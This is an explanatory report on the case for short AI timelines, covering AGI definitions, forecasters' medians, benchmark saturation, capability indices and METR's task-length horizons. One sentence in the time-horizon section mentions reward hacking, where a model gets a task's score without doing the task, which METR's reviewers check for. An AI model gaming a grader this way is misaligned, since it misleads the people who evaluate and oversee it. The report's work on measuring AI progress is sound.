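# Arguments for short AI timelines from benchmark saturation, scaling laws and the confidence of lab leaders

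## What short timelines claim, and what would count as evidence

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. People have short timelines if they think transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI) will more likely than not arrive within about five years. As recently as 2024, this was a minority view among researchers. When Feng and colleagues polled 138 of them for a workshop on AGI that year, 16.6% chose five years or less and 37% chose twenty years or more.

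Much of the case for the minority view rests on three observations. AI models score near the maximum on tests of their ability soon after researchers write them, performance improves predictably as developers use more computing power, and the heads of the leading laboratories say such systems are near. How much these observations prove depends first on how "such systems" are defined.

### The milestones

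In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI is defined by ability, roughly as AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most intellectual work, but forecasters draw the line in different places. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, collects eight related definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which leaves open what work counts and how much of it is "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard and score models in ten domains, including reasoning and memory. They put GPT-4 at 27% of that standard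 and GPT-5, released in 2025, at 57%.

Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

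The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about the full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

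Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording does not really support this, since the question was when machines *could* be built, whether or not anyone used them. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, and phrasing probably accounts for much of the 69 years. This is a reason to treat any single date from such a survey as uncertain.

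But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Participants in another forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This bar is somewhat lower than the AI Impacts survey's because it excludes physical work, and the participants had seen more recent progress. Even so, the 17-year gap between the answers seems too large for wording to explain. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

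Many forecasters who expect rapid progress now avoid the word AGI and instead ask when AI will take over the work of building AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that the leading company, if forced to choose, would give up its software engineers rather than its use of AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone and still employ all its engineers, because engineers and AI together may get more done than either alone.

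The counterpart for research is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather have AI alone do its research than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now think this milestone will probably fall in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also forecast a broader milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

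The gap between such milestones is also part of the forecast. In April 2025 Eli Lifland put the automation of coding at 2030 and AGI one year later. He could be relaxed about definitions because he expected automated research to bring the remaining abilities soon afterwards. Anyone who doubts that step can conclude little about AGI from an accurate forecast of the Automated Coder, and even less about transformative AI.

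### The median and the most likely year

A timeline is properly a probability distribution over dates, so a single year taken from it could be the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival. The mode is the most likely single year.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the following decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives only a 26% chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year, and her median is the end of 2029. The median in AGI forecasts is usually later than the most likely year, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late or never.

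*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known short-timeline scenario, describes in dated episodes how AI might automate AI research and then surpass humans within the year of the title. The team later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. At publication, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for AGI, and Eli Lifland, a co-author, had 2031. Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median moved later before they finished. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the prose, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the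 futures the team had in mind.

Several newspapers nevertheless compared the old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind, and so misreported how far the authors had pushed back their dates. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI, gives the like-for-like changes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of roughly two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, a delay of roughly three and a half. Both men have since moved their dates earlier again.

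A forecast with a late median can still include some chance of an early arrival. The researchers whose combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027. So someone can reject short timelines, as this report uses the term, and still think AGI within a few years is likely enough to prepare for.

### The argument in its usual form

Readers need some knowledge of how developers build a language model to follow the argument for early dates. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text. The network predicts each next word, and the program adjusts the network's parameters, which number in the billions or more, so that the network assigns a slightly higher probability to the actual next word.

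The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic checker grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make well-graded behaviour more common. From 2024, developers had striking success applying this to problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

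Developers can also improve a model's answers without changing its parameters by using more computing power when it answers, called test-time compute. The model produces a longer chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts from which the system picks the most frequent answer. OpenAI found that o1, its first reasoning model, solved more coding problems the longer the company let it work, up to 100 times longer than normal. A buyer with an important enough problem can therefore pay more to get better results from the same model.

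Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a representative case for AGI by 2030 in a March 2025 article. He began with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which developers had been increasing more than fourfold each year. Better algorithms also roughly tripled what each operation could achieve every year, so *effective* compute grew about twelvefold a year. Todd also included reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at answer time, and "scaffolding", software that gives a model memory and tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal as an agent.

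He argued that all of these would keep improving until at least 2028, and then extended the recent trends in test scores to that year. On those trends, AI in 2028 would have expert knowledge in every field, reason better than humans, and complete projects of several weeks without help.

Todd cared less about whether such systems deserved the name AGI than about whether they might speed up AI research. Better AI would then produce still better AI, and he thought a century of scientific progress might follow within a decade. He also argued that the question should be settled soon, because spending, electricity supply and the research workforce cannot keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. Either AI reaches the point of acceleration by about then, or progress slows considerably. This argument makes acceleration more likely in the next few years and less likely in the years just after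 them.

Todd thought the company leaders were probably too optimistic. One objection he took especially seriously was that AI might master every well-defined task but remain poor at the long, ill-defined work that makes up most jobs, including searching for new research ideas.

The three signals enter this argument with different premises:

- **Benchmark scores** bear on the date only if the tests measure what a research team or a firm would actually need from the system, including the parts of the work that are hard to grade.
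- **Scaling laws**, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from the compute, data and parameters used to train it, support a date only if lower error goes on turning into useful ability, and if developers can keep paying for the growth in compute.
- **The leaders' confidence** counts as evidence to the extent that they know things outsiders do not, and would speak differently if AGI were far away.

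Even if all of this is true, AI will not be transformative until capable models accelerate AI research and the economy changes in response to what they can do.

### How much a signal should move a forecast

Signals like these are easy to overrate because they are vivid. A more disciplined measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

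Suppose models had a 90% chance of exhausting most of today's tests if AGI were less than five years away, and a 30% chance if it were further off. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which supports the claim that AGI is near, while a ratio below 1 would count against it. But the usual tests may simply suit what AI is good at, so that models had a 75% chance of exhausting them whether AGI was moderately or very far off. The ratio would then be 1.2, and the same record scores should hardly change anyone's mind.

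To apply the ratio, a forecaster converts the starting probability (the prior) into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. A prior of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The table below works through the three signals twice, starting from this prior each time. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Evidence counted so far | If the signals are independent | If they largely overlap |
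|---|---|---|
| Prior only | odds 0.25 (20%) | odds 0.25 (20%) |
| Benchmark scores | × 3 = 0.75 (43%) | × 3 = 0.75 (43%) |
| Scaling trends | × 3 = 2.25 (69%) | × 1.3 = 0.98 (49%) |
| Leaders' statements | × 3 = 6.75 (87%) | × 1.2 = 1.17 (54%) |

The forecaster's probability of short timelines ends near 87% if the signals are independent and near 54% if they overlap. The results differ because each later ratio has to account for the evidence already counted. Once the forecaster has counted the benchmark scores, the ratio for scaling is the probability of the observed trends given those scores and short timelines, divided by their probability given the same scores and longer timelines. If the scores already made the trends likely in both cases, the trends add little. The forecaster then calculates the ratio for the leaders' statements in the same way, taking both the scores and the trends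 as known.

There are good reasons to suspect that the three kinds of evidence overlap heavily. A handful of companies build the models that set record benchmark scores. Researchers fit scaling curves to models from the same companies, whose leaders have seen those models when they make their forecasts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in November 2024 that the rate of progress was continuing. In December, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with record results in mathematics and science. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI, and Todd thought the change was connected to o3. Anyone who had already updated their timeline on o3's published scores had little reason to update it again because of Altman's change of tone.

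Outside forecasters rely on the same benchmark scores. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Unexpectedly high results on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, helped bring it to 2032 by the end of 2024. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, opens with the predictions of the three company heads. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But they also report that prediction markets often move quickly after a major model release. Methods that respond to the same releases will tend to agree, even if people misinterpret those releases.

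The overlap is partial, which is why the smaller ratios in the table are above 1. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in 2020, before most of the benchmarks in current use existed, and the figures for chips and investment do not come from test scores. Company leaders see models before outsiders do, and they also see what those models do for their own staff.

The most useful evidence would be an observation that would be unlikely unless short timelines were right. Sarma and colleagues propose two such observations: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They argue that either would require people with longer timelines to revise their assumptions. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that growth of twofold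 or less would be evidence for longer ones.

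## Benchmark saturation: what it is and how fast it happens

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. People loosely call a benchmark saturated once the best models score close to 100%. The reason scores have stopped rising matters to forecasters. The models may have mastered the task, or the test may have too few questions, or too many faulty ones, to show the remaining differences between models.

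### What counts as saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions for saturation. The top models' scores must be so close that chance could explain the gaps, and they must also be near the highest score the test allows. If the top models tie well below that maximum, for example with scores between 40% and 42%, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new training method may well separate the models again.

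Saturation is different from human-level performance. If experts average 70% on a test, models can pass that mark and still have different scores up to 95%, so the test remains useful for comparing them. Models can also tie at the ceiling of a test that no human has taken.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap between them by its standard error (SE), which is roughly how far the gap would vary by chance with a limited number of questions, n. The saturation index, S, then follows from this ratio, R:

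- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- S = exp(−R²)

The index, S, is 1 when the models tie exactly and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the standard error. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the gap is 0.22 standard errors (R) and S is 0.95. The standard formula divides the variance by the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks do not look artificially precise.

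Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks drawn from developers' reports on their own models and from widely cited papers. The benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old. Twenty-nine had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The share with an index of at least 0.7 was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five, not a statistically significant difference. But age and size did stand out when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, though the formula partly guarantees this. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

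"Nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" therefore means that nearly half of these benchmarks no longer separate the top five models, which is a weaker claim than that models have mastered them. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high even when scores are low, because the formula uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. If the scores in the example above were 42% and 40%, the index would be 0.98, higher than for the models at 92% and 90%.

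The cut-offs are also sensitive to the method. Replacing the square root of n with n lowers the index in the 92% example from 0.95 to 0.38. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their sample, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking barely changed.

### How long benchmarks last

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs several of its own benchmarks. The table below lists some well-known cases, treating a score of 90% as roughly "near the ceiling". The dates in the first four rows come from the developers' own launch results and could shift by some months if the models were prompted differently.

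| Benchmark | Content | Released | A model at 90% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) | about 3¼ years |
| MATH | competition mathematics | March 2021 | September 2024 (o1) | about 3½ years |
| GSM8K | school word problems | October 2021 | March 2023 (GPT-4) | about 1½ years |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | November 2023 | November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2 years |
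| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | hard mathematics, up to advanced graduate level | November 2024 | by September 2026 | under 2 years |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | July 2025 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | just over 1 year |

Benchmark lifetimes do not shrink steadily, since the school arithmetic test lasted less time than the graduate science test. But FrontierMath lasted less than two years even though it was far harder than the older tests. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check.

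The best score on FrontierMath's main set, Tiers 1–3, was 40% at the end of 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it had reached 94% by September 2026, far ahead of most forecasts, including his own. Tier 4 scores rose more steeply. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4 and about half of the main set early in 2026. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to many of the solutions, then announced a Tier 4 score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by 12 September AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

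However, these scores do not all come from the same version of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version came out in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. On the old version, a model could solve a faulty problem correctly and still lose the point.

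The faulty problems could explain at most about 30 points of the rise from 40% to 94%. In the extreme case where no model could score on any of them, a model with 40% on the old test would have solved about 70% of the sound problems, and the true rise would be from 70% to 94%. Some of the errors were probably minor, so the true starting point lies somewhere between 40% and 70%. Progress was fast even on the least favourable assumption, but the headline figures may overstate it considerably.

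Tier 4 also shows that a benchmark can seem saturated in the everyday sense but have low saturation by Akhtar and colleagues' definition. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's table, which gives four leading models scores of 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8% and 73.2%. These match 40, 36, 36 and 30 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. If the fourth model's score is used in place of the missing fifth, the saturation index is about 0.18, which counts as low. The best model was nearly at the ceiling in September, but the test could still distinguish it from the others.

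OpenAI also announced that the same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which models struggled to learn from their earlier attempts. Saturation is common among leading benchmarks but far from universal.

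### Why raw percentages mislead

Looking back on his forecasts, Todd wrote that he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A simple model from the theory of testing explains why this is nearly right.

Suppose that the probability p of solving a task depends only on the AI model's ability a minus the task's difficulty d, through the logistic function:

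p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a fixed test the difficulty does not change, so any change in log-odds is a change in ability. Treating a whole benchmark as if its tasks were equally difficult, one can convert scores as follows:

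| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 94% to 97% | 3 | 0.72 |
| 40% to 94% | 54 | 3.16 |
| 70% to 94% | 24 | 1.90 |

Doubling a very low score counts as a gain of about 0.7, as does halving a very low failure rate. The last two rows are for FrontierMath. The gain there was about 3.2 if the old and new scores are comparable, and 1.9 in the extreme case where the faulty problems lowered the earlier score as much as possible.

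The same formula explains why benchmark scores seem to jump suddenly. If ability rises by one unit every six months, a score that starts at 2% will go to 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75% and 89%. The score stays low for a year, climbs quickly, then climbs more slowly, even though ability rises at a constant pace. So a sudden jump on one benchmark, or a plateau near the top, is poor evidence that the pace of progress has changed.

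Log-odds magnify noise at both ends of the scale. A model that solves 40 of 41 problems instead of 39 gains 0.72 in log-odds, about as much as one whose score rises from 2% to 4%. If it solves all 41, its log-odds are infinite.

### How a capability index joins benchmarks

One unit of log-odds on a mathematics test need not represent the same gain in ability as one unit on a coding test. A small gain in ability takes a model past most of a test's tasks at once if they are about equally hard, but the score rises gradually if their difficulty varies widely. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that, with a fixed number of questions, designers can measure a narrow range of ability precisely by using questions of similar difficulty, or a wide range with more noise by varying the difficulty.

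A capability index puts many models and benchmarks on one scale. The method adapts item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They then assume that

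score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A steep slope means that the tasks have similar difficulty. A simplified example, with every slope set to 1, shows how the equation links models that have never taken the same test:

1. An old model scores 50% on an easy test. Set both its capability and the test's difficulty to 0.
2. A newer model scores 88% on that test. The log-odds of 88% are 2, so its capability is 2.
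3. The newer model also takes a hard test and scores 12%, for which the log-odds are −2. The hard test's difficulty must therefore be 4.
4. The latest model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, with log-odds of 1. Its capability is 5.

The latest model is thus five units above the old one. It would score about 99% on the easy test, and the old model would score about 2% on the hard one, so neither test alone could have measured the gap. The comparison is possible because the newer model took both tests.

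Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the recorded ones. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to connect the tests. Only differences in capability have meaning in the equation, so they set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common sense.

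Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their method did not assume a steady rise, since the calculation used neither release dates nor computing power.

Epoch AI now publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built from 41 benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

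### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the 17 models that held the ECI record at some point between December 2021 and December 2025. It fits a single straight line to their scores, and then two lines that meet at the date giving the best fit, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

Because there were only seventeen data points, the researchers repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples. The two-line model did better in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. The 90% confidence intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. Progress probably got faster, but it is much less clear by how much. The researchers did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve that steadily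 steepens.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later tested a wider range of curves by how well each predicted held-back data. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. Two separate straight lines predicted best. This matters for timelines because two straight lines suggest that a new training method raised the pace once, whereas a steadily steepening curve would suggest that progress speeds up further progress.

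The faster pace has at least held since. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That was 16 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 15 points a year. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, a score that *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Measured from GPT-5, this is about 19 points a year.

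That one score is weak evidence of a second acceleration. A week earlier, Epoch had moved the index to a new statistical model, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, and some of the eight points between Astra and Fable 5.2 may come from the change. Saturation also creates a problem for the index. A perfect score implies infinite ability, so the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one, and the results depend on the value chosen, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. This choice matters more for the best models as they get perfect scores on more benchmarks. It also has practical consequences because the evaluation group METR used a version of the index when it assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, as Globaia notes.

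### Does fast saturation show fast progress?

Benchmark designers pick tasks that current models mostly fail but might learn to do. A test that models already pass is useless, and few people would adopt one on which models seemed likely to score zero for twenty years. This selection is part of the reason benchmarks saturate quickly.

Suppose designers always set a new benchmark's difficulty so that the best model scores 5%, and retire it when the best model reaches 90%. Each benchmark then spans about 5.1 units of log-odds, assuming scores rise with ability at the same slope on all of them. If ability grows by one unit every four months, each benchmark will last around 20 months, whether AGI is three or thirty years away. Short lifetimes are therefore evidence about how fast models move along the scale, but not about how much of the scale remains. On its own, the fact that models exhaust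 tests quickly is only weak evidence for short timelines, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

The successor to FrontierMath illustrates this selection, because its designers in effect removed everything that people or models had already solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. New questions can also lower scores without such an explicit filter. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved only six or seven of ten new research problems set by mathematicians.

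A capability index avoids much of this objection. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty, D, from the results of models also tested on other benchmarks, so a benchmark designed to be harder gets a higher D and the starting score no longer matters. When models saturate a series of increasingly hard benchmarks, each in about the same time, their measured capability rises, as the ECI has recorded. The index trend is therefore better evidence of rapid progress than any list of benchmark lifetimes.

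But Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard the newest tests are, because nearly all the available scores lie at the flat bottom of the curve, where large differences in ability hardly change the score. The index also cannot correct for the kinds of task designers choose. If hardly anyone builds benchmarks for some ability, perhaps because it is hard to grade, a lack of progress in it will not affect the trend.

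This would matter little if all abilities rose together, which is the assumption behind a single scale. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how well one number summarises scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. A single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after the first reasoning models. The groups contained only eight and four models, so this is weak evidence, but Epoch's own figures also suggest that abilities do not all rise together. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has 167. A one-number index also works poorly for tests that are trivial for people but hard for AI, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes, and these tests may be the most relevant for judging the distance to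 AGI.

Faulty questions make a benchmark's ceiling uncertain. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the record scores on several benchmarks, and the curves levelled off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern. However, each curve rests on only seven or eight points, and the one for HumanEval, a coding test, levelled off at an impossible 104%. If a test's real ceiling is 93%, a model scoring 92% has nearly reached it, and a rival scoring 94% may owe its lead to guessing the wrong answers in the key.

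A score near the ceiling also doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. In a small study, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found that the top five models on a standard coding benchmark scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another, but their scores on GPQA Diamond spanned 9.1 points. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

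Some of the lost information may be recoverable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge compared how different models had solved questions that they all got right. The researchers used those comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder questions. Their average squared error was about a fifth of what they got by assuming that each new model would match the average of models from the previous six months. But when they applied the method to judges and models from late 2024, it badly underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, and so missed the kind of change that a forecaster would most want to catch.

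Even with a perfect index, a forecaster couldn't turn a trend of 15 points a year into an arrival date without knowing the score at which AI could do the work of a research team. Nobody knows that score, and researchers can't derive it from the way they construct the scale.

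## Time horizons: measuring progress by the length of tasks

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure, and its chart now appears in most arguments about timelines. The unit is easy to understand, since most people have some idea of what a colleague gets done in an afternoon or a week, while few could say what 174 index points amount to. METR also chose to measure length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for any single step.

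### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts from a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, from looking up a fact to jobs that take about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

Skilled people then attempt the tasks while being timed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work from the same instructions as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in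 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR did this for 29% of the tasks.

The AI model gets the same instructions, along with software that lets it run code and use other tools. It makes six independent attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the task as intended.

The last step is to fit a curve. METR uses the logistic function that also underlies the capability index, but puts the logarithm of human time in place of an unknown difficulty. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes, then

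ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, a model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.7 would succeed on 89% of 8-minute tasks, 50% of 64-minute tasks and 11% of 8.5-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the length at which the curve passes through 80%, is only about 16 minutes, so someone who needs 80% reliability can give it tasks only a quarter as long.

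The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task set. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

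This limits how much a user can gain by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. If only the mixed third of tasks varies, with even odds on each attempt, three attempts produce at least one success on about 63% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. Every attempt had the same result in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

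### The trend since 2019

In METR's first chart, which covered models released from 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53 others, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows how far horizons have risen. Its first five rows come from that release, so they still contain a mistake in the statistical fit that METR corrected in March 2026.

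| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
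| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. On the revised set of tasks, horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate, though less. With the old set, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. The revised set shortened it by lowering the estimated horizons for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that the two sets therefore measure slightly different things.

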